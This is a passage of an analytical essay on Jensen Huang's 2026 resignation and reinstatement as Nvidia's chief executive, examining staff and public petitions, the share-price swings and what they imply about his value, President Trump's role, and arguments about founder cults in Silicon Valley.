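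The number of public signatures grew quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* reports 130,000, Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) more than 150,000 by 15 November, and TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* 175,000. Most of the signers had no power over Nvidia's board. They did not work for the company, so they could not threaten to resign, and they gave up nothing by signing.

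According to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments*, Nvidia staff had filled an internal suggestion box with pleas for Huang's return by the day after he resigned. Wired, which had seen the internal correspondence, wrote more cautiously that "some" employees wanted him back, as quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026). The organisers of the public petition claimed that more than 7,500 current employees had signed it, though Evertiq cautions that nobody can verify the signatures. By 20 November the number of signers describing themselves as employees had reached 10,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026).

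Even if all 10,000 were genuine, the campaign was much weaker than the one at OpenAI. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in January 2025 and has probably grown since, so 10,000 would be little more than a quarter of its staff at most, compared with 96 per cent at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware notes that some employees did not want Huang back. Reports of the campaign mention a demand for his return but no collective threat to quit, and no competitor had offered to hire everyone. Like OpenAI's staff, Nvidia's engineers had a financial motive, because Nvidia pays them partly in shares, which were losing value.

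Huang drew on the campaign when he offered to return on 17 November. *The fall of Jensen Huang* (Reece, 2026) quotes his long post on X, which described "an outpouring of calls" from employees, investors, business partners and customers. Huang wrote that many of them were still contacting him directly, and that he would be honoured to return if the board decided this was best for the company. The post contains no threat, although it might have reminded directors that he was still in touch with Nvidia's customers. Reece thought he was unlikely to return.

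The directors unanimously refused that evening, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects Jensen Huang's Offer to Return as CEO* (2026). By then the petition had well over 150,000 signatures, the internal post was at least five days old and the famous people had all spoken. George (2026), a former chief executive of the medical-device maker Medtronic, had already urged people not to mistake the noise for the company's interest in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros*. He argued that the board had neglected a national security problem and had finally recognized it. So the campaigns alone did not persuade the directors. Whatever did persuade them happened in the following days, during which the shares fell much further and President Trump intervened.

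### What the shares did

Nvidia's shares were already falling from an October record when Huang resigned. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026), this makes it hard to separate the effect of his departure from a wider worry that AI companies were overpriced.

Nvidia's shares dropped 13 per cent on the morning of the resignation, 12 November, and AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) puts the loss for the week so far at about $800 billion. Investors then seem to have calmed down. AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns; shares briefly fall more than 14%* (2026), an automated digest that relies on Chinese press reports for the figure, gives the day's close as $166.19, only 4.3 per cent below the previous day's. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes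 Rise* (2026), the shares lost 12.75 per cent over the five trading days to 13 November while the main American indexes rose, so the fall was specific to Nvidia and not part of a wider market decline.

Pringle (2026), in *Nvidia stock teeters again after reports Jensen Huang is already discussing*, reported that the shares were down another 2 per cent before the market opened the following Monday, at just over $158, although the press was saying that Huang had begun to discuss a comeback. If investors had badly wanted him back, the news should have lifted the share price. Perhaps they disliked the uncertainty more than they liked the prospect of his return.

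Good results did not stop Nvidia's shares from falling. On 17 November the company reported quarterly revenue of $116 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, and announced that it would not reinstate Huang. By the morning of Friday 20 November the shares were more than 29 per cent below their level at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026), and shares in other AI companies were also falling. Nvidia's shares lost 14 per cent that day, according to a Washington Post opinion piece cited by Mowshowitz.

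On Monday 23 November, with Huang back, the shares rose by about 31 per cent, a gain Parekh puts at nearly $1 trillion. This returned them almost exactly to their price before he resigned, because the 31 per cent was measured from a price that had fallen 23 per cent since his departure (0.77 × 1.31 ≈ 1.01). They were still about a fifth below their level at the end of October, as the rise had in effect reversed the loss from his leaving but not the losses from the scandal and investors' doubts about AI spending.

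If the 23 per cent fall is measured to Friday's close, the shares were only about a tenth below their pre-resignation price on Thursday night, a week after he resigned, and more than half of the loss came on Friday, during a general rout in technology shares. The directors who met that weekend faced a much worse situation than when they had refused him.

### What a 31 per cent rise is worth

Whether Huang is worth 31 per cent of Nvidia, or nearly $1 trillion, depends on how likely investors already thought his return was.

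Set Friday's share price at 100. It was an average of two possible prices, the one Nvidia would have with Huang and the one it would have without him, weighted by how likely investors thought each outcome was. Monday's price of 131 is the price with Huang. Suppose investors had put the chance of his return at p, and that nothing else changed over the weekend. Then the share of Nvidia's value tied to his return is

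(1 − 1/1.31) / (1 − p)

If nobody had expected Huang back, p is 0 and Friday's 100 is the price without him. The 31-point difference is then 24 per cent of the 131 price with him. If investors had given him some chance of returning, Friday's price already included part of the benefit, so the price without him must have been below 100 and the share tied to him is more than 24 per cent.

Betting markets give a rough value for p. *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11% on Sunday* (Grigera Naón, 2026) found that bettors on Polymarket put Huang's chance of being the next chief executive at about 11 per cent on Sunday evening, behind the Nvidia manager Ian Buck at 13 per cent, and at about 19 per cent early on Monday. On Kalshi, a rival site, his chance was about 16 per cent just before the news. A week earlier, before the board's refusal, bettors had put his chance of returning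 by the next year at 40 per cent, according to Pringle.

| Chance of a return, p | Basis for p | Share of value tied to the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody expected it | 24% |
| 0.1 | Close to Polymarket on Sunday evening | 26% |
| 0.19 | Polymarket early on Monday | 29% |
| 0.3 | For illustration | 34% |
| 0.4 | Odds reported on 16 November | 39% |

The row for 0.1 is probably the most accurate, because Friday's price came before Trump's public appeal on Sunday night. But these odds are a weak guide, because Polymarket's bettors had staked only about $11 million on a question worth hundreds of billions to shareholders. Grigera Naón also notes that bettors on Kalshi had given Trump only a 20 per cent chance of calling for Huang's reinstatement before December. CBS News' *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* profiles Edwin Dorsey, aged 28, who bet on the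 reinstatement and has since bet that Huang will stay.

About a quarter of the company's value is still a startling amount to attribute to one person. But the calculation compares Huang with the situation that Friday, when Nvidia had an interim chief executive, an unfinished search and a share price that was falling fast. The gap between Huang and a capable permanent successor with a year in the job could be far smaller. Some of Monday's rise reflected relief that somebody was in charge, and a well-chosen outsider might have produced a good part of it.

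The rest has at least three possible sources. Huang may be unusually good at running a chip company. He also has access to Washington and Beijing that nobody else at Nvidia could match, and Reuters' *Jensen Huang's Comeback to Nvidia Underscores His Outsized Grip on AI* (2026) attributes his comeback to his influence over government and markets as well as the AI industry. Investors may also have expected the government to enforce export controls less strictly against Nvidia because the president had just helped to restore its chief executive. Mowshowitz thinks Nvidia will go back to selling as many chips to China as it can, which would be bad for the United States and might be very good for the shares. The 31 per cent rise in the share price doesn't show how much each of the three contributed.

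On the day of the resignation, the industry analyst Nick Patience argued that demand for Nvidia's systems does not depend on who is chief executive, and that the company has planned its products years ahead. This gives some reason to think Huang's talent for chips was not the main concern. He was also Nvidia's chief strategist, dealmaker and main channel to the American and Chinese governments, jobs that would not pass easily to a finance chief. The doubled revenue reported on 17 November fits this view, since customers were still buying while investors sold.

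Subtracting the whole market's movement that day, the usual way to isolate the effect of one company's news, does not work here. Mowshowitz reports that American shares gained more than $3 trillion on 23 November, so about two-thirds of the gain went to companies Huang does not run. Some of them borrow from Nvidia or rely on its guarantees, and their shares presumably rose because he was back. Subtracting the market's rise would therefore remove part of the effect of his return, but leaving it in would credit him with any unrelated optimism among investors.

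Later share prices haven't settled the question. By 7 December the shares were falling as Congress questioned Huang, according to CBS News. Investors might have feared losing him again, or started to wonder whether they had overpaid to get him back.

### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz draws a much darker conclusion from the same fall and rise, calling the return a triumph of "deliberately setting things up to collapse without you".

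1. Huang had arranged Nvidia so that it would fail without him.
2. His supporters threatened the directors with that failure.
3. Directors who faced it could not keep him out, whatever he had done.

The first premise contains a claim of fact and a claim of intent. On the facts, eleven days were too few to show whether Nvidia would have failed. The share price collapsed, but no evidence has emerged that customers cancelled orders or that engineers left in numbers, and the strain on Kress was unsurprising because she was doing two jobs. Mowshowitz can show only that investors feared a failure. For a board, that fear may be almost as serious as failure itself, because a low enough share price reduces employees' pay and makes a company that guarantees other firms' debts less credible as a guarantor.

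The evidence that Huang intended to make himself irreplaceable is weaker. According to Patience, the chief executive set the board's agendas while Nvidia had no chair, so Huang had considerable influence over whether the directors discussed running the company without him. His 60 or so direct reports and his dismissal of succession planning are also consistent with such an intention.

On present evidence, Huang probably became hard to replace without planning to. He had run Nvidia for 33 years, since it had almost no employees. In that time a founder naturally accumulates relationships, knowledge of past decisions and the final say on new ones, and each year the arrangement works is another reason to leave it alone. Huang has long defended his many direct reports on the ground that information travels faster through fewer layers of management, and the structure arguably spreads knowledge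 widely enough to produce several successors. *Are tech founders and CEOs 'too big to fail?'* (Revell, 2026) reports experts' complaints of weak succession planning across the big technology companies. If the same gap appears at company after company, long tenure and lazy boards explain it better than a private plan of Huang's, though that explanation reflects poorly on Nvidia's directors.

The staff's support for Altman, who had been chief executive for about four years, is harder to explain by tenure alone. Sutskever's memo accused him of setting his executives against one another. If he did, the staff would have had no obvious rival to gather around. But much of Sutskever's material was secondhand, and the executives united behind Altman.

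The second premise fits OpenAI well but Nvidia badly. A threat is an offer to cause harm unless someone complies, so whoever makes it must be able to choose whether the harm happens. OpenAI's employees had that choice, but Huang's admirers mostly did not. When Musk compared him to "Michael Jordan at his peak level", or Ghodsi wrote that Nvidia ran on Huang, they were predicting trouble, not promising to cause it. Shareholders who sold were mostly trying to avoid a loss, and no single shareholder could have stopped the fall in the share price by holding on. Mowshowitz also accuses Huang's supporters of threatening "the scalps of anyone who dares oppose them", meaning attacks on critics. That may be true, but attacking critics is different from threatening to wreck the company.

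The third premise is that Nvidia's directors could not keep Huang out, but they did so for six days after he offered to return. They gave way when refusing had become much more damaging, so they could have kept him out, but only by accepting great harm. Directors owe a duty to shareholders, and a board that believed a quarter of the company's value was at stake had a proper reason to reconsider. Mowshowitz comes close to conceding this in the same post, where he calls it unacceptable for Huang to stay and a danger to national security, but then allows that Nvidia without him "may be an even bigger danger".

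Mowshowitz had predicted that Huang would not be reinstated. Under the heading "I Got This One Wrong", he writes that he was "more wrong" than others who merely thought it unlikely. He says his chief mistake was not seeing how thoroughly Huang had set Nvidia up to collapse without him, and that another was not expecting a market fall big enough to bring in the president.

The candour is welcome, but it also shows how Mowshowitz reached the first premise. He added the claim that Huang had built a house of cards only after the original forecast failed, to explain why it had. A large fall in the shares explains the failure just as well, without any claim about what Huang intended.

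The argument still has force even if Huang did not intend this. A chief executive who never trains a deputy gets the same protection as one who schemes for it, and other chief executives can see that. Telling the two apart would require evidence of whether directors ever asked Huang to name a successor, what he answered, and whether capable deputies left after he blocked them. Some of that evidence should be in Nvidia's board minutes, and the directors could testify to the rest.

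## The president's part in Huang's return

The falling share price gave Nvidia's directors a reason to want Huang back, but it did not settle whether he was a security risk. President Trump's administration answered that question over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, while Trump himself campaigned for Huang's return.

### From the Justice Department to the vote

When Nvidia announced the reinstatement, it acknowledged only "input from senior levels of the United States government" and named no officials. Trump and the people around him told reporters far more, so many of the details come from people who were pleased with the result and had reason to exaggerate their part in it.

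- Monday 16 November. Reporters asked Trump whether Nvidia should reinstate Huang. "I would not mind that," he answered, according to Mollman, in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. He also doubted that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, was a spy. The board refused Huang's offer the next day.
- Friday 20 November. Trump, just back from a summit in China, told a White House briefing that he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back". The New York Times reported that he decided around then to do whatever he could for Huang, despite the concerns of his own security agencies. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes the passage.
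- The weekend. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, told Trump that the Justice Department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang. Parekh takes this from The Information, which also reported that Vice President JD Vance relayed the message to Nvidia's board at Trump's direction. Stanciuc (2026), in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*, summarises the New York Times's version, in which Vance worked to get the board two assurances: that the administration did not see Huang as a security threat, and that he was not facing criminal charges.
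- Sunday 22 November, evening. Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that he hoped the board would rehire Huang. He spoke with Huang that night as well, according to Political Wire's *Trump Spoke to Nvidia Board About Jensen Huang* (2026).
- Later that night. Trump telephoned the board meeting to argue for Huang, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. The directors voted unanimously for reinstatement.
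- Monday 23 November. Trump told CNBC, "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," and added that he had convinced them.

Reports conflict over whether Trump called into the meeting. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC he had. *Totally involved* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Trump did not say whether he had dialled in himself, only that he was "represented" there. In the interview, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), he said he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly". By his own account, then, he spoke to directors. He probably did so during the meeting, but that is less certain.

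It is also unclear whether Trump took Huang's side before or after he heard from the Justice Department. He told the New York Times that he had consulted Blanche and Jay Clayton, his intelligence chief, before recommending anything. But he called publicly for Huang's return on the Friday, and The Information dates Blanche's message to the weekend. Unless Blanche had told him something earlier, Trump chose a side first and checked afterwards. He said he checked because he could not back Huang and then see somebody indicted, which is a narrower concern than whether Huang was safe to have in charge of Nvidia.

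The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. Blanche reportedly said that his department had no evidence of wrongdoing. Nvidia's directors said they were "confident" that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC that a "very thorough investigation" had "exonerated" Huang, though in the same interview he limited the security assurance to "everything we know". ABC News' *I made the deal* (2026) reports that ABC asked the White House which investigation Trump meant.

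### Information, persuasion and pressure

A board may properly use information from anyone, including a government. It may also listen to persuasion, meaning arguments it can reject without suffering for it. Under pressure, the board would suffer for refusing. Directors who give in may still be serving the company, but they are no longer judging the chief executive on the merits.

Blanche's message was mostly useful information. Defence lawyers often ask prosecutors whether a client is the target of an investigation, and Nvidia's directors had good reason to want to know before they voted. The weakness was that they heard the answer from politicians who wanted Huang back. Joon Kim, the lawyer investigating for the board, could have asked the department what it had and had not examined.

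Vance therefore passed on facts while also working for a particular result. According to Stanciuc, one of Huang's allies set up a private 45-minute call between Huang and Vance, as part of a lobbying effort that the Financial Times traced to the hours after the resignation. Nobody brought Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, into the talks, and the same allies may have kept her out. Parekh cites a Bloomberg report that she and other senior managers learned of the decision only at the last minute. The directors apparently did not consult them about who should run Nvidia, though they had heard from Vance on the question.

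Trump worded his Sunday post as persuasion, saying only that he "hoped" for a result, but the post was public. If the directors had refused again, they would have faced shareholders on Monday morning who knew that the president was offering to remove the security problem.

The telephone call came closest to pressure. Nobody has reported a threat, and Trump may simply have praised Huang. But directors hardly needed to hear a threat to feel pressure. Trump leads the government that decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and federal investigators were already looking into the company. Directors would also have remembered that in August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, another American chipmaker. Intel kept Tan, and agreed that month to give the government a stake of about 10 per cent.

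On CNBC, Trump praised the directors for being reasonable and said that if they had fought, "it would have been a disaster, in my opinion". This could be a forecast about the share price or a hint about what he would have done. He also said that they had been much easier to convince on Sunday than "a week and a half ago", because the shares had fallen in the meantime. That suggests an earlier attempt to convince them, though no other account of one has appeared.

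The security assurance was probably the most important of these steps. By the weekend the directors already had a strong financial motive to reverse themselves, but reinstating a man whom American agencies linked to a suspected spy would have been reckless without some word from the government. The directors cited the assurance in their announcement. The call may have hurried them or persuaded any who were still reluctant.

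### Why the White House cared

Concern about the markets is Trump's best-documented motive, because he admitted to it. When asked whether the sell-off had influenced him, he said "Probably so", but added that the long term mattered more because Huang had "other chips in his brain that nobody else knows about". Curi and colleagues report that Huang's allies told the president he was "too big to fail", a phrase usually used for banks whose collapse would bring down others. One of their sources said Trump was pushing harder than Huang was.

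The same allies appealed to Trump's distrust of the intelligence agencies by portraying Huang as the victim of "deep staters", meaning officials who secretly work against elected leaders. Earlier in the year, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had sent senior officials a memo on the intelligence about Alice Huang. A senior official told Curi and colleagues that it never established that Huang was compromised or had knowingly broken the law. The accounts that distrust of the agencies motivated Trump come from unnamed people, several of whom had taken sides in the quarrel.

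A third reported motive is support for open-weight AI. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and adapt the models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those of their leading models. Curi and colleagues write that Trump and Vance saw Huang as a champion of open models, which they thought gave Americans more control at lower cost. The Information reported much the same, and also reported a wish to keep the closed-model companies from becoming too powerful. Neither Trump nor Vance has publicly given this as his reason for helping Huang, and Parekh calls it only a potential reason.

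It is documented that Trump owned Nvidia shares, but not that they influenced him. Gioino puts the value of Trump's holding at the end of 2025 between $12.5 million and $58 million, making it one of his three largest in a single company. A 31 per cent rise would add roughly $4 million to $18 million to a holding of that size. His latest disclosure showed purchases of up to $380,000 in Nvidia shares a few weeks before the scandal. Lincicome (2026), in *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga*, adds that Trump had earlier bought heavily a week before his administration loosened the export rules on Nvidia's H200 chips.

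The White House says that outside advisers manage the money without direction from Trump, and the disclosures do not contradict this. But a president who leaves trading to advisers still knows, or can look up, what he owns. Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, worries that officials may pursue policies that raise the value of their shares. Federal conflict-of-interest rules do not formally bind the president. The suspicion is reasonable, but Trump had both a financial and a political reason to want a market recovery, and he would have had the same political reason if he had owned no shares.

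### The charge of state capitalism

On the evening of 23 November the Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which is conservative and usually friendly to business, accused Trump of practising state capitalism. Under state capitalism, the government steers companies that remain largely in private hands, sometimes by taking stakes in them. Raw Story's *Trump's 'political bailout' of ally unmasks the real reason* (2026) summarises the editorial. The editors called the intervention "a political bailout" and argued that Trump had treated export controls as optional and put his political wishes ahead of national security. They compared him with Xi Jinping, China's leader, who can give orders to private companies and ignore the law when it suits him.

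Much of this is hard to dispute. The president told a private company's directors whom to appoint, then boasted about it on television. Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026) quotes the Journal's news reporters calling the campaign "unprecedented".

The editors' most serious allegation has less evidence behind it. They inferred that Trump had assured Nvidia it would escape punishment for possible breaches of export or securities law if it rehired Huang. They noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, had opened an accounting inquiry, "or at least it had" before the assurances. Such a bargain would be an abuse of the law and far worse than lobbying. But the assurances that reporters have described concerned Huang personally and the evidence so far, and saying that there are no charges does not promise that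 there will never be any. The directors might still have hoped for leniency, and Trump did nothing to discourage that hope when he announced the result of an investigation before it had ended.

The charge also came from people who seldom agree with the Journal. In Truthdig's *Jensen Huang and Trump’s Crony Intervention* (2026), Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, makes a similar complaint from the left. Before Huang returned, Lincicome, of the libertarian Cato Institute, had argued more broadly that a government that is supposed to be a referee had become a player. In that position officials can push a company to serve political ends, while its executives lobby for lax enforcement. In early December Semafor reported that Trump had also floated a government stake in Nvidia, which would make Lincicome's argument apply directly to the company. The Journal's editors attacked the idea in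 a second editorial, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s $30 billion corporate shopping spree draws scathing rebuke from WSJ* (2026).

### Jack Ma and Alibaba

On the day Huang returned, Parekh compared the affair to that of Jack Ma, who stepped back from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba under pressure from Beijing and was later allowed back in.

Ma co-founded Alibaba and retired as its chairman in 2019. In October 2020 he gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators. Less than two weeks later they halted the stock-market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Ma made almost no public appearances for about three months. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. Ma spent long periods abroad, and his public rehabilitation came only in February 2025, when he attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders.

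Ma's case resembles Huang's more closely than Altman's does in one respect. Ma and Huang each built a company that their government regards as a national asset, and each recovered his position with the approval of a head of state. Parekh writes that Huang now owes his job in part to the president. That obligation can influence how a chief executive behaves for years, for instance when the government wants a favour or when he disagrees with its policy. Altman owed a good deal to his staff and to Microsoft for his return, but he owed nothing to President Biden.

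The likeness is much weaker in how the two men fell. Ma offended the state, which then punished him and his companies. Huang was on excellent terms with Trump, who had given him the National Medal of Science on 8 October. American officials did contribute to his fall. The first reports about him drew on intelligence findings, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called for an outsider to replace him. But they were working against what Trump turned out to want, and Bessent softened his position only on the Sunday Trump made his appeal. A Chinese minister could not have quarrelled with Xi in this way on television.

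Ma also did not lose or regain a post like Huang's, since he was no longer running Alibaba when the trouble began and did not become its chief executive afterwards. Comparing Huang with Ma therefore leaves out the board, which is the main subject of the comparison with OpenAI. Nvidia's directors could have refused Trump without risking prison, and members of Congress from both parties questioned Huang within two weeks of his return.

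Intel's case is a closer match to Nvidia's than Alibaba's is, because it involves the same president, the same industry and a board that had to decide how to respond to him. Intel's directors kept a chief executive whom Trump wanted gone, so a board could refuse the president, though the government ended up with a tenth of the company.

### The case for listening to Washington

The best defence of Nvidia's directors is that only the government could tell them whether Alice Huang worked for a Chinese agency. Trump says they asked for the assurance. If he is right, they were right to ask, and would have deserved much harsher criticism if they had voted without asking.

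There is also a reasonable economic argument for the president's involvement. Nvidia's shares make up a large part of many Americans' pension savings, the company guarantees other companies' debts, and the fall in its share price had pulled down much of the market. Governments sometimes take an interest in who runs such a company. In 2009 the Obama administration forced out Rick Wagoner, the head of General Motors, while it was deciding whether to lend the carmaker more public money. Calling the president's involvement "unprecedented" is therefore a little too strong, though GM had asked the government for a rescue, while Nvidia had just doubled its revenue.

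Neither argument justifies everything Trump did. The need for a security assessment justified giving the directors an answer, ideally a written one from officials with no stake in the result, but not campaigning for a candidate. Trump's answer was also partly about the danger of losing Jensen Huang. When CNBC's interviewer raised a report that Alice Huang had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, he replied, "Well, who isn't in contact?" and said that losing Jensen Huang's brainpower would be a far bigger threat. That may be a sensible view of the national interest, but it weighs one danger against another, whereas Nvidia's directors told the public that there was no risk at all.

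Similarly, the economic argument gives the government a reason to want stable leadership at Nvidia, but not necessarily Huang's. The government might also have calmed investors by saying publicly that the company's export licences and contracts were safe under any competent chief executive, which would have left the choice to the directors.

### No president in 2023

No evidence has emerged that any government pressed OpenAI to take Altman back. Biden was in San Francisco that week for the Asia-Pacific summit where Altman spoke the day before he was fired, but he had no known part in what followed. Regulators took an interest only later, and they were not trying to choose OpenAI's chief executive. In December 2023 Britain's competition authority began to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and early in 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission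 was looking into whether OpenAI had misled investors.

OpenAI's directors also faced a powerful outsider, Microsoft. Its part resembled the White House's in that each supplied something the chief executive's supporters inside the company could not. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave believable, and the administration's assurance made it possible to defend Huang's return.

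But Microsoft and the staff were acting within their own rights, since employees may quit and a company may hire whom it likes. Trump's power over Nvidia came from export licensing and law enforcement, which the public entrusts to a president for other purposes. Nvidia also had no alternative to the American government, whereas OpenAI could in principle have found other researchers and another investor, however painfully.

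Trump's intervention weakens the comparison most where commentators use it to argue that founders can no longer be removed. Altman came back because people with a direct interest in OpenAI demanded it. Huang's supporters had not been enough on 17 November, and the later fall in Nvidia's shares came so close to the president's intervention that nobody outside the boardroom can separate their effects. The directors probably needed Trump's assurance, in which case Huang's return depended on a friendship that most founders do not have. If the fall in the shares would have been enough on its own, Nvidia is a second company that could not part with its leader.

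## The argument that founders have become a cult

Staff, investors and a president all acted as though Nvidia could not do without Huang. Critics of the tech industry argued that so many people believed this because Silicon Valley admires founders so much that it no longer holds them to ordinary rules. Marketplace's *Why Silicon Valley can’t let go of its superstar CEOs* (2026) compares Altman's 2023 return with Huang's. Its guest, the political communication professor David Karpf, considers the myth of the charismatic founder basic to the industry's culture.

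### Admiration, dependence, votes and trust

In a cult of personality, people excuse in a leader what they would punish in somebody else. *I rischi del “culto del fondatore”* (2026), from the Italian news site Il Post, describes the Silicon Valley version as an overlap between a company's image and its boss's. But a chief executive can also be hard to remove for reasons that have little to do with admiration.

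| | Why the chief executive stays | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Cult of personality | Admirers excuse the conduct | Admirers lose faith, which evidence alone may not achieve |
| Key-person dependence | The company would lose much of its value or working ability | A trained successor |
| Voting control | The chief executive can outvote everyone else | A sale of the shares, or new voting rules |
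| Earned trust | A good record gives people reason to expect good decisions | Bad results or a broken promise |

Voting control is the easiest of these to check. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares, because his shares carry extra votes. Nvidia has no shares with extra votes. Jayakumar (2026), in *Running Nvidia like a family firm*, puts Huang's stake at about 3.58 per cent, less than that of Vanguard or BlackRock, two firms that invest other people's savings. Other shareholders therefore have more than 96 per cent of the votes.

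Neither man's return depended on his votes as a shareholder, and Altman owned even less of his company than Huang did. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he had only a small indirect interest through an investment fund. Shares would not have helped him, because the nonprofit's directors chose one another.

Votes don't guarantee a return either. Travis Kalanick had about 16 per cent of the votes at Uber when investors forced him out in 2017, and more than 1,000 employees petitioned to have him back. He never returned as chief executive.

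### The critics' argument

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. People credit a company's success to one person.
2. This credit makes the person seem irreplaceable.
3. Directors, investors and politicians then waive the rules for that person.

In the Financial Times column *Nvidia’s ‘great man theory’ is flawed*, Thornhill (2026) focuses on the credit given to Huang. The title refers to a nineteenth-century idea, usually associated with the historian Thomas Carlyle, that exceptional individuals drive history. Thornhill objects that no industry depends more than chipmaking on thousands of anonymous designers, engineers and manufacturers around the world, but many people treat Huang as if he were the whole industry. Trump told CNBC, "We have to protect our geniuses, and he's certainly a genius." Most retellings even credit Huang alone with founding the company, although Hindustan Times'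 *How Jensen Huang shaped Nvidia’s journey* (2026) notes that he started it with two other engineers.

*The Romance of Leadership* (Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich, 1985) describes experiments in which people read about companies and explained what had caused their results. Participants credited or blamed the leader more when the results were extreme, whether good or bad. Nvidia's results have been about as extreme as any company's, so people probably give Huang too much credit, though the experiments don't show how much he deserves.

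Success also changes how people judge a leader's methods. The journalist Tae Kim wrote that Huang came to favour fear and anxiety as ways to motivate staff, and Marketplace's *To understand Nvidia, take a look at its CEO and culture* (2024) presented him and the company's culture as the key to its success. Two years later the New York Times reported that he had long used humiliation to manage people, and that more than a dozen current and former employees had described insults. *The dark side of Jensen Huang's genius* (O'Malley, 2026) discusses that report. Both accounts may describe much the same behaviour, which seemed scandalous by 2026 even though it had been seen as a reason for Nvidia's success two years earlier.

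Anderson (2026), in *Too Important to Fire*, is most effective against the step from giving founders credit to calling them irreplaceable. Anderson borrows the engineering term "single point of failure", which means a component whose failure brings down a whole system because nothing can take over from it. Engineers try to design such components out. Anderson argues that Huang's defenders describe this same weakness and offer it as proof of his greatness. Huang is 63 and has had 33 years to train a successor. Anderson credits part of this argument to Steven Levy of Wired, who called the lack of preparation a serious failure of leadership.

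This is a good criticism of Huang's management, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people merely imagine he is irreplaceable. If Nvidia really would fail without him, his admirers are right about the danger, even if he behaved badly in creating it. Anderson partly sees this, and suspects that somebody among thousands of engineers and executives could run the company. A critic can't consistently argue both that Huang made himself a single point of failure and that he is easy to replace.

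Jayakumar, who studies family firms, gives the most detailed account of waived rules. He thinks Nvidia behaved like a family business even though it does not meet the usual definition, which requires concentrated ownership and control that passes down the generations. Huang's daughter, son and son-in-law all held influential jobs there. Jayakumar cites reports that colleagues felt nobody could say no to the daughter, Madison Huang, and that more than a dozen experienced leaders had left. The family-business scholars Alain Verbeke and Liena Kano call it "bifurcation bias" when a firm treats relatives and old loyalists as more valuable than other staff and exempts them from the usual standards.

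Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. *Jensen Huang's family ties to Nvidia* (Tronco, 2026) reports that Huang's children earned $2.55 million from the company in its 2026 financial year, and that Nvidia says he had no role in setting their pay. That is a lot of money for most families but a small amount for Nvidia. The reports about colleagues matter more, although they rely on the memories of people who may have had grievances. Employees might also have kept quiet because Huang had power over their careers, whether or not they admired him.

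Jaipragas (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return is a new low*, argues more broadly that the return belongs to an age of impunity in which wealth and power outweigh accountability. Rothman (2026), writing from the American right in *The Limits of the Great Man Theory of Business*, similarly argues that business genius should not confer immunity, especially when national security is at stake. Both are right that Nvidia announced no penalty. But "impunity" is too strong, since Huang lost his job for a time and then had to answer to Congress. Powerful people can also escape punishment without being admired, so impunity alone is poor evidence of a cult.

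### The defence of founders

*Jensen Huang and the end of the ‘lol nothing matters’ era* (Newton, 2026) traces Silicon Valley's attachment to founders back to investors who pushed founders out of their companies and regretted it. Friendster, an early social network, removed Jonathan Abrams in 2004, went through several chief executives and eventually tried to become a games business. Sean Parker lost his job at the contacts company Plaxo, joined Facebook as its president, and negotiated the voting control that Mark Zuckerberg still has. Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, launched in 2005 promising never to remove a founder.

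Newton, writing on the day Huang resigned, thinks the attachment to founders has produced value, because it let them make bigger and longer bets than investors would otherwise have tolerated. The problems came later, when founders who had needed protection from investors became billionaires who lobbied for their own interests and came to believe they knew better than the public as well.

The best-known defence of founders is the investor Paul Graham's 2024 essay *Founder Mode*. Conventional managers hire capable people and leave them to run their departments, whereas founders work directly with people several levels down. Graham argued that founders can do this in ways hired managers cannot. There are two plausible reasons. A founder remembers why the company made its past decisions, including the ones that failed. Staff and investors will also follow a founder through several bad years,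 when they might give up on a hired manager after two. Nvidia needed that patience for its software for general computing on graphics chips, which took many years to pay off.

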